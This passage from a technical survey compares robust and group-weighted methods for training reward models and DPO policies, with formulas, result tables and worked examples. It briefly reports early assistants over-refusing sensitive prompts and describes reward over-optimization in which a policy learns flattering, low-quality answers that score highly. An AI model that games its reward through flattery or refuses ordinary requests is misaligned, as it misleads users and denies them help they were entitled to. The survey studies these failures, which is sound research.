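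Dr. DPO gained between 2.6 and 4.1 points. It gained even when no label flips were added, which suggests that the original labels were already noisy. But the added flips were random, and the results aren't broken down by group, so they don't show what happens to a minority whose labels are consistently different.

KLDPO was tested on data better suited to giving hard pairs more weight. Xu and colleagues used a reward model to score ten responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, which should leave few mislabelled pairs. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the math score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These tests measured the policy's abilities, not preference accuracy. The reweighting was also very strong, since at $\tau = 0.01$ a pair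 gets 7.4 times the weight of another pair whose loss is 0.02 lower.

Xu and colleagues also developed a Wasserstein version, WDPO. Searching for the worst way to move every pair would be impractical, so they add a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \rho_o \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell\|^2}$$

where $z$ stands for the training example and $\rho_o$ sets the strength of the penalty. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so an implementation has to use a numerical representation such as embeddings. WDPO's gains were smaller than KLDPO's. On a three-billion-parameter model, it raised the instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.62, while KLDPO reached 0.74.

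For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameter error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is now the number of training pairs. Ordinary DPO's bound shrinks faster, as $n^{-1/2}$, though a better proof might close this gap.

### Uncertainty about each pair's label

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that sets over whole pairs are too pessimistic because they can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses. It argues that the real uncertainty is about which response people prefer, since developers know how they collected the prompts and responses. Its method, DPO-PRO, weights all pairs equally and perturbs only the preference probability within each pair.

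If a share $q$ of judgments favors one response, the method uses a chi-squared set around $q$. The worst-case probability has an exact formula:

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

clipped to stay between 0 and 1. The sign is minus if the model already ranks that response higher and plus if it ranks it lower. With $q = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0.1$, training aims for a probability of 0.61 when the ranking is right and 0.89 when it is wrong. DPO-PRO therefore pushes harder on pairs that the model ranks against the majority, and it discourages large score differences on ambiguous pairs. With only one label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square root is zero and the method is identical to DPO. Developers then need several judgments per pair, or an artificial allowance for error.

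The paper compared the methods on UltraFeedback with a share of the training labels reversed. The table gives each policy's win rate, the percentage of its responses that a reward model scored above the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | No reversals | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
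| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The paper states that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but both other methods beat it when 30% of the preference labels were reversed. The 60% test is unusual because most of the labels are wrong, so a cautious method does better simply by learning less from them. Dr. DPO, which assumes that most labels are correct, did worst in that test.

In a second test, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, had language models write reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the preference labels reversed, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. They report that DPO-PRO also matched a method in which the model revises its own answers, while using much less computation per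 answer.

The assumption that prompts and responses are reliable suits DPO with regularly refreshed data, but is less suitable for a fixed reward model because the policy's responses drift away from those in the training data.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a KL set within each pair for a different purpose. They want the reward model to learn large score differences for clear preferences and small ones for ambiguous preferences. If $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, each pair gets its own scale $\tau$:

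$$\min_{\tau_0 \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}} \; \big[-\tau \ln \sigma(m/\tau) - \kappa\tau\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and $\ln 2$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $\tau$ is proportional to the size of $m$. With $\kappa = 0.365$, it is half that size, so every correctly ranked pair gets a push of 0.12 and every wrongly ranked pair a push of 0.88, unless $\tau$ hits one of its limits. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the push would shrink toward zero as a correct lead grows.

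With limits of 0.1 and 5, the method raises the score difference from 2.9 to 14.7 for a pair with 95% agreement and lowers it from 0.85 to 0.08 for a pair with 70% agreement. In three simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, it raised the policy's return by 6 to 28% without consistently changing preference accuracy. For language models, it improved DPO's win rates on summarization and dialogue, again with similar preference accuracy. Hong and colleagues describe their aim as "orthogonal" to distributional robustness, and the method is a poor choice for protecting a group.

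### Which pairs each loss emphasizes

The next table compares the losses on the same batch of four pairs. The middle columns show the factor by which each method multiplies a pair's ordinary push. The last column gives the predicted probability of the majority's choice when annotators split 75/25 on every pair.

| Method | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 2.3 | Prediction for a 75/25 split |
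|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.25$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1.6$ | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| WDPO, $\rho_o = 0.5$ | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 1.61 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.18 | approaches 1 |
| Adaptive scaling, $\kappa = 0.365$ | 1.25 | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| DPO-PRO, single labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

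The WDPO row assumes that every pair's score difference is equally sensitive to changes in the input and that training doesn't alter this sensitivity. In practice the penalty reduces the sensitivity, which would also shrink the score differences.

With $\beta' = 1$, the default, Dr. DPO's loss is the negative log of the average probability that the model assigns to the labels. This loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to the majority's choice on every pair. That may be harmless if the 25% of labels that disagree with the majority are mistakes, but if they are a minority's views, the model reflects them even less than it would after average-loss training.

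Some methods called "robust DPO" have no uncertainty set over pairs or labels. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, take the worst case over possible rewards, which lowers the reward of responses that appear in few comparisons. On the HH data, their reweighting left preference accuracy at 58%.

### When pair-level robustness protects a group

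A simple bound connects pairs to groups. If a group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, training on that group alone would give each of its pairs a weight of $\frac{1}{\alpha n}$. CVaR at level $\alpha$ allows exactly this, so

$$L_g \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low loss for every group of at least that size, even if nobody knows the groups exist. Zhai et al. and *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) add that a large enough chi-squared set gives an upper bound on CVaR, and therefore on the loss of each such group. The table shows the smallest set of each kind that contains a group of a given size.

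| Group's share of pairs | CVaR level | Total variation radius | Chi-squared radius | KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.30 |
| 1.5% | 0.015 | 0.985 | 32.8 | 4.20 |

The total variation radius of 0.4 that did best on RewardBench includes a distribution made up entirely of one group only if that group supplies at least 60% of the pairs. Smaller groups still get some protection, because the radius includes every mix in which a group's share rises by up to 40 points. The difficult safety pairs from the earlier example could rise from 1.5% of the data to 41.5%.

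For chi-squared sets, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) recommends a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, or half that in the convention used here. The group's distance, calculated directly, is $\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$. For the safety pairs, the recommended radius would be 2,156 instead of 32.8, which would make training far more pessimistic than the guarantee requires.

The same paper notes that its bound gets tighter when losses vary more between groups than within them. With preference labels, losses usually vary more within groups. If annotators split 75/25 on every pair and the model predicts 0.75, every group has an average loss of about 0.56. But each minority label has a loss of 1.39, so CVaR at any level up to 0.25 is also 1.39. Most of the loss that CVaR training targets is then label noise, which doesn't indicate how well the model does on any group.

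Pair-level robustness works best when a group's labels are clean and the model gets most of the group's pairs wrong. RM-Bench's Hard math comparisons fit that description for the ordinary Gemma model. Similar pairs in the training data would probably be among the hardest in any batch.

The safety pairs would benefit less, because the model already ranks about half of them correctly and makes many mistakes on other pairs. CVaR at a level of about 0.25 would train on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the safety pairs would get only 2.8% of the weight, the same as their share of the errors that Just Train Twice would collect. Group DRO could raise that share as much as needed to reduce the group's loss, but only if the pairs had group labels.

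## What robust training gains and what it costs on average

Few studies compare a group-weighted loss with an ordinary one on preference pairs with known groups. The main ones use small models and mostly simulated preferences, and none applies group DRO to an explicit reward model. They still give some idea of when simple reweighting is enough and how much it can reduce average performance.

### An early case: helpful and harmless comparisons

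Group weighting in reward model training goes back at least to 2022. According to Ramesh and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses, with a parameter $\lambda$ that set a group's importance and had to be chosen by hand.

The same project had trouble balancing the two groups. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that the policies had over-optimized harmlessness, which was easier to learn because "I can't answer that" already scores well on prompts designed to provoke harm. They partly fixed the problem by training the policies on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Group DRO automates this kind of correction, but only for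 failures that raise a group's loss, whereas this one appeared in the policy's responses.

### Groups that differ in size, difficulty or both

Ramesh and colleagues tested when adaptive weights help by training a small linear policy on 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups. The correct parameters were (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other, so no single set could fit both exactly. They compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with the ordinary losses and with losses that weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size, over 20 seeds.

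When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the pairs, inverse-size weights achieved most of the improvement. The robust methods did slightly better, though in one variant GR-IPO exactly matched the inverse-size weights. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, inverse-size weights had no effect, while the robust methods lowered the worst-group loss. The robust methods had their largest advantage over inverse-size weights when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

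A lower worst-group loss did not always mean better responses. In one variant, the groups had identical features, so the policy couldn't tell them apart. When these groups differed in difficulty, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO, but its top-ranked responses had lower true rewards in the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO did best on true reward in that variant.

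### Five countries

To test GR-IPO on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country and listed the possible answers, and each response was a single letter. Over five seeds, GR-IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and its losses were more even across countries.

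GR-IPO shifted weight toward the second and fifth groups, which were already behind before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most questions, so weighting groups by inverse size would have reduced its influence. The experiment didn't include that weighting as a baseline, but the result suggests that group size was not the main problem. The result also fits the researchers' statement that their method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard.

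The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper shows the results only in plots, and the test set is a tenth of the data, with 31 to 71 questions per country. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for a single country is 5 to 8 points. Some of the gain may also have come from GR-IPO's learning-rate schedule, which cut the rate when the worst-group validation loss stopped improving, while IPO's cut it when the average validation loss did.

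### Majority and minority users

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest figures for explicit reward models, using two sets of simulated users. On Personal-LLM, each of 100 simulated users weighs the scores of ten existing reward models, so unevenly that most users effectively follow a single model. The minority is the 15 users whose choices agree least with the others'. On DSP, 500 simulated users each prefer one of five writing styles. Two styles account for 85% of users, and the three minority styles account for 5% each.

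The table gives preference accuracy in percent. P-RLHF adds a learned vector for each user to the reward model's input. The fairness penalty discourages differences between users' reward distributions. The specialist row shows a P-RLHF model that the researchers trained further on minority data alone. Its overall accuracy is calculated using the group shares.

| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | Personal-LLM all | DSP minority | DSP majority | DSP all |
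|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| P-RLHF, fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| P-RLHF, reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 78.1 |

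The second and fourth rows are nearly a like-for-like comparison. Both methods fine-tune Qwen3-4B with the same adapter settings, learning rate and number of epochs, and the reweighted version uses P-RLHF as its backbone. On Personal-LLM, reweighting raised accuracy for both groups. On DSP, accuracy rose by 3.1 points for the minority and fell by 2.0 for the majority. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points because 85% of the pairs come from the majority.

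The 3-point gain on Personal-LLM amounts to only nine of the 300 pairs in its minority test set. The tradeoff on DSP is better supported because DSP has 1,500 minority pairs and 8,500 majority pairs, although the paper reports no error bars.

The reweighting was also very mild. Minority pairs had a weight of 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3, and the researchers reported the value that was best for the majority among those that improved fairness. On DSP, even a weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to 19%. Group DRO could have changed the weights much more, with better or worse results. The majority's 2-point loss is surprisingly large for such a small change, and variation between runs may explain part of it.

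Information about the user mattered far more than the weights. Replacing an ordinary reward model with P-RLHF raised minority accuracy on DSP by 38 points and lowered majority accuracy by only 0.4 points. The ordinary model had to give everyone the same ranking, so it ranked most of the minority's pairs incorrectly.

### Specialists and distillation

Zhao and colleagues' own method, PAFO, aims for a Pareto improvement, which means that at least one group does better and none does worse. It has four steps:

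1. Train a personalized reward model on all the data. The majority dominates this model, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on each minority group's data to get that group's specialist.
3. For every training pair, compute the score difference from the specialist for that user's group, and convert it into a probability with the sigmoid function.
4. Starting from a minority specialist, train one final model on a mixture of the Bradley-Terry loss and a distillation loss, which rewards matching the specialists' probabilities.

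The final model needs the user's identity and history but no group label. Compared with P-RLHF, it raised minority accuracy by almost 5 points on both datasets, and majority accuracy by 1.8 points on Personal-LLM and 0.3 on DSP.

PAFO trains for longer than P-RLHF, but two of the paper's other tests make it less likely that the extra training explains the gain. When the majority's model supplied all the target probabilities, minority accuracy hardly changed, at 71.3% on Personal-LLM and 69.6% on DSP. When supervised fine-tuning replaced distillation, minority accuracy rose to 73.7% on Personal-LLM but fell to 67.4% on DSP.

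PAFO's single model recovers only part of what the specialists learn. On DSP, the minority specialist is 13.1 points more accurate than P-RLHF on minority pairs, while PAFO is 4.8 points more accurate. A system with access to each user's group label could send minority users to the specialist and everyone else to P-RLHF. Accuracy would then be 82.7% for the minority, about 8 points better than PAFO, and 78.4% for the majority, 0.3 points worse.

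The paper's theory is weaker than its experimental results. It shows that distillation moves the student in a combination of the directions that would improve each group, with non-negative weights, plus an error term. But the proof assumes that the relevant specialist always gives the annotator's choice at least as high a probability as the student does. This will sometimes fail in practice, because specialists make mistakes on comparisons that the student gets right.

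### Closing a gap is a different goal

Choi and colleagues limit the differences between groups instead of targeting the worst one. In the simplest version of their method, FARO, $q_g$ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice in group $g$, and every group must stay close to a reference group:

$$|q_1 - q_g| \le \gamma_g$$

A second version applies the limit separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. A third compares groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

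Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for each broken limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\theta) + \lambda^\top C(\theta)$$

Here $C$ measures the violations and $\lambda$ contains the penalties. An inner loop trains the reward model until the objective stops changing much. An outer loop then raises the penalties on any limits the model still breaks, and the two loops repeat.

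A small gap can coexist with poor accuracy in both groups. Suppose developers can choose between three models:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 65% |
| Levelled down | 64% | 63% | 1 point | 63% |
| Worst-group training | 78% | 71% | 7 points | 71% |

If the limit is 5 points, only the levelled-down model passes, although both groups would be better off with ordinary training. FARO still minimizes the average loss within the limit, so it would avoid this model if a better one also met the limit, but sometimes none does. If group B's labels are so noisy that no model can exceed 70%, a 5-point limit keeps group A at 75% or below, however clean its labels are. A gap limit makes sense when unequal treatment is itself the harm, but less sense when the aim is to help the worst-served group.

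Choi and colleagues trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of questions that measures social stereotyping. With the simplest constraint, Gemma 2 2B's bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2% on those questions and rose from 83.2% to 83.9% on questions that gave enough information to answer. The baseline was the original language model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of training on PRISM. BBQ also doesn't measure preference accuracy by group. In a better-controlled comparison on census data about employment, the constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

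### When the average has to fall

Average-loss training, if it reaches its minimum, gives the lowest possible average loss on the training data. A model with a lower worst-group loss can match that average but not improve on it. Robust training therefore raises the average training loss unless the same model minimizes both objectives.

Before that point, all groups can often improve together. Some small change to the parameters lowers every group's loss at once unless there are non-negative weights $a_g$, summing to one, for which the gradients cancel:

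$$\sum_g a_g \nabla L_g(\theta) = 0$$

For smooth losses, every Pareto-efficient model satisfies this condition. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other achievable model does better for one group without doing worse for another. A reward model may be far from efficient if its training stopped early or if it lacks an input it needs. In that case, improving it for the weakest group need not make it worse for any other.

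Average accuracy on new pairs can also rise for reasons the training loss doesn't capture. Shrinking the reward margins on majority pairs from 3 points to 2, for example, raises the loss on those pairs without changing any ranking. The extra weight on high-loss groups may also push the model toward features that generalize better. And the test data may contain a different mix of groups than the training data. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), which doesn't use preference data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and average accuracy from 55% to 70%. Both had plenty of room to improve because ordinary training had failed so badly on some groups.

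Drops in average performance are more typical in standard classification tasks. In Sagawa and colleagues' three tests, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points after tuning.

*TPO* reports average accuracy for group reweighting in DPO, though its groups are clusters and its preference labels come from reward functions. Across two models and five test conditions, reweighting changed average accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.2 points, with a mean change close to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose by a mean of only 0.35 points. The largest drop in average accuracy, from 86.9% to 84.9%, came on the smaller model when the test data matched the training data, and worst-group accuracy also fell slightly. In the same setting, the full method, which also guards against altered prompts and flipped labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 85.1% with practically no change in the average.

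Whether a given tradeoff lowers the average depends on who uses the system. If the minority gains $d$ points and the majority loses $c$, the average rises only if the minority's share of users exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+d}$$

On DSP, reweighting gained 3.1 points for the minority and lost 2.0 for the majority, so the average would rise only if the minority made up more than 2.0/(2.0 + 3.1), or about 40%, of users. The minority made up 15% of the simulated users, so the average fell. With the two groups weighted equally, it would have risen by about half a point.

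### Mixing the average and the worst case

Developers don't have to choose one objective or the other. Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixture:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The weights $\mu_g$ define the average, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for average-loss training to 1 for group DRO. The online algorithm updates the adversarial weights $q_g$ as before, but the gradient step uses $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi q_g$, so no group's weight can fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$.

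The next table applies the mixture to the earlier conflict example, in which a 90% majority and a 10% minority prefer opposite responses and the model's input doesn't identify the group.

| $\chi$ | Weight on the minority | Predicted probability | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.580 |
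| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.630 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.671 |
| 0.44 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |

Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the minority's loss by 0.14 and raises the average loss by only 0.007, because the average is flat around its minimum. Raising $\chi$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the minority's loss by 0.08 and raises the average by 0.04. As long as the same group stays worst, training stops where a further small reduction in that group's loss would be $(1-\chi)/\chi$ times the resulting rise in the average. At $\chi = 0.2$, this ratio is 4.

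The losses change smoothly here, but the rankings don't change until the tie at 0.44, so minority accuracy stays at 20% until then. Developers who care about accuracy have to measure it at each setting.

Even a small share of the average in the objective is useful, because pure group DRO treats two models with the same worst-group loss as equal even if one of them is better for every other group. Any $\chi$ below 1 breaks such ties in favor of the better model, provided that every $\mu_g$ is positive. The mixture can also select compromises that no fixed weighting would, such as model Z in the earlier example, which has a loss of 0.6 on both groups. With equal $\mu_g$, the mixture selects Z whenever $\chi$ is above 0.2.

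*TPO* interpolates in another way, by limiting how far the group weights can move from the training proportions. With two groups, this is equivalent to the mixture, and in the conflict example a radius of 0.18 gives the same weights as $\chi = 0.2$. With more groups, the mixture shrinks the weights of all groups except the worst in proportion, whereas the radius limit takes weight from the group with the lowest loss first.

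### Choosing a point on the curve

Developers can choose $\chi$ in five steps:

1. Before training, write down the largest acceptable drop in average accuracy or the lowest acceptable worst-group accuracy. Define the average by the expected mix of users.
2. Train with $\chi$ at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, with several seeds each. Most of the cheap gains are likely to be at the low end.
3. Measure every group's accuracy on validation pairs, and discard any setting that another one matches or beats in all groups.
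4. Among the rest, apply the rule from step 1.
5. Report the chosen setting's results on separate test pairs.

Step 3 can narrow the choice considerably. Among the DSP results, PAFO beats both P-RLHF and its reweighted version in both groups, so neither is worth choosing on accuracy alone. The version with the fairness penalty remains an option because its majority accuracy is 0.3 points higher than PAFO's. The minority specialist also remains, although its majority accuracy is no better than chance. Pareto efficiency rules out bad options, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group's accuracy.

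Choi and colleagues drew a similar curve for Gemma by varying the KL coefficient $\beta$, and found the tradeoff most favorable when $\beta$ was between 0.03 and 0.1. They also proved that such a curve exists under their assumptions, but the proof doesn't show how steep it is, which developers need to know.

### Collecting more data for the weak group

New data can improve the tradeoff between average and worst-group performance, while reweighting only shifts the balance between them. In the earlier example with 40,000 pairs, collecting another 600 difficult safety pairs would double their number and enlarge the dataset by only 1.5%. The model would also see new pairs rather than the repeats that upsampling produces.

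A quick way to estimate the benefit of collecting more pairs for the weak group is to train the reward model twice, once with all of the group's existing pairs and once with a random half. If the part of the error caused by lack of data shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, doubling the data will gain about 0.7 times what halving it lost. For example, if halving the data lowers the group's accuracy by 4 points, doubling it should raise accuracy by about 2.8. If halving makes no difference, more pairs of the same kind probably won't help, and the errors are more likely to come from noisy labels, conflicting preferences or a missing input.

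The new pairs also have to contain what the model needs to learn. In the harmlessness data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators picked the more harmful of two responses so they could keep probing the model for weaknesses. Beyond the first turn of a conversation, the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a very good reply looks like, such as one that explains why a request is harmful. Weighting those pairs more heavily couldn't have supplied the missing examples. The researchers planned to collect new comparisons in which annotators would choose the best response.

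## Whether the gain survives policy optimization

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Policy training uses the reward model's scores to train a policy that generates new responses, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with policy performance, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

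Malik and colleagues trained policies on several reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Among eight strong reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but their policies' scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the least accurate of the eight produced the highest-scoring policy.

How well a benchmark predicts policy performance seems to depend on what it measures. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted human votes better than its average score did. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual users' preferences tracks best-of-N and PPO results more closely than accuracy on other benchmarks does. Neither result shows that raising worst-group accuracy through robust training improves the policy.

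### How optimization can undo the gain

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer to one group's prompts. Ordinary answers (60%) have a true quality of 0 and a reward-model score of 0. Good answers (39%) have a quality of 1 and a score of 1. Flattering answers (1%) have a quality of −1 but a score of 2. Among pairs of different kinds of answer sampled from the reference model, the reward model ranks 96% correctly.

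The table shows the ideal policy for several values of the KL coefficient $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | KL from the reference model | Good answers | Flattering answers | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 3.31 | 21% | 79% | 1.79 | −0.58 |

As the policy is optimized, the reward model's mean score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then collapses. This is called over-optimization. Flattery was rare in the test pairs, so it hardly affected accuracy, but optimization made it common in the policy's outputs. Group DRO could also miss this error, since an error in so few of a group's pairs barely changes the group's mean loss.

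Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. The ideal policy depends on the score divided by $\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect on it as halving $\beta$ but doesn't change accuracy. Robust training can shrink score differences, as it did when two groups disagreed and group DRO produced a tie. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that low accuracy and low variance in the rewards can each harm RLHF, and that the most accurate reward model wasn't necessarily the most effective. A robust reward model could therefore rank a group's responses better but give the policy a weaker signal to learn from.

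*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the policy's win rate. It found a weak correlation for IPO, but this disappeared among models of the same size. The gains in preference accuracy from *TPO* are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the text its policies would generate.

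### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that a single reward cannot match every group, apply the worst case to the policy. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward $r_u$ for each group and then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort annotators into groups with a version of EM that assigns each person entirely to the most likely group, and fit a reward model to each group's pairs.
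2. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward and make a PPO update using that group's reward model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Ramesh and colleagues' result that a robust policy step adds nothing doesn't apply to MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one policy for everyone. They assumed that the policy has access to each user's group.

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on one shared reward wrote positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

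The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model reached 66.8% accuracy on the first and 70.4% on the second. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% on the first and 42.0% on the second.

GPT-4 also judged the trained policies on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the original Tulu2-7B, for the two groups in each of three datasets.

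| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Averaged over the datasets, MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate is about 10 points above that of the 10:1 policy. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Its average advantage there is only 3 points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

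### Small groups, cost and the scale of each reward

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie review experiment with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF performed worse for the minority as the minority's share shrank, and came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%, as in the original experiment. A small group's reward model is trained on little data, and the max-min objective can't correct a reward that is wrong.

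Their remedy adds a shared linear layer, followed by a separate output for each group. Comparisons from all groups train the shared layer, much as in Park and colleagues' personalized rewards. In tests on sentiment, math and dialogue, they report win-rate gains of up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that competing objectives make training unstable. They also point out that it is sensitive to the scale of each group's rewards. If one group's rewards run from −4 to −1 and another's from 2 to 5, the first group's reward is always the lowest, so the policy ignores the second group. The difference between these ranges may be meaningless, which was Shirali and colleagues' objection to maximizing the lowest group reward.

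They normalize each reward by subtracting a term that depends on the reference model:

$$r_u(x,y) - \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r_u(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

This cancels any constant added to a group's rewards, but the spread of the scores still affects the result. With $\beta = 1$ and two equally likely responses, one group's scores of 0 and 1 become −0.62 and 0.38, while another's scores of 0 and 2 become −1.43 and 0.57. The group with the wider spread now has the lower average, so it looks worse off under the reference model.

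MPO avoids reinforcement learning in the combination step. Developers first train one policy $\pi_k$ per preference, for example with DPO. They then combine the policies as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

and an algorithm finds the weights $\lambda_k$ that solve the max-min problem with normalized rewards. The cost moves to deployment, because the system has to keep several policies in memory.

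The researchers tested a seven-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, with GPT models as judges. The table shows each method's lowest win rate against the reference model across the three objectives, in percent. Reward Soups combines the separately trained models with equal weights.

| Method | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
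| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF came last in both columns, behind a method that doesn't target the worst case. The comparison is not entirely fair, because MaxMin-RLHF used existing public reward models, while the MPO policies learned directly from the preference data. The groups were also three objectives rather than three populations.

### Group invariant policy training

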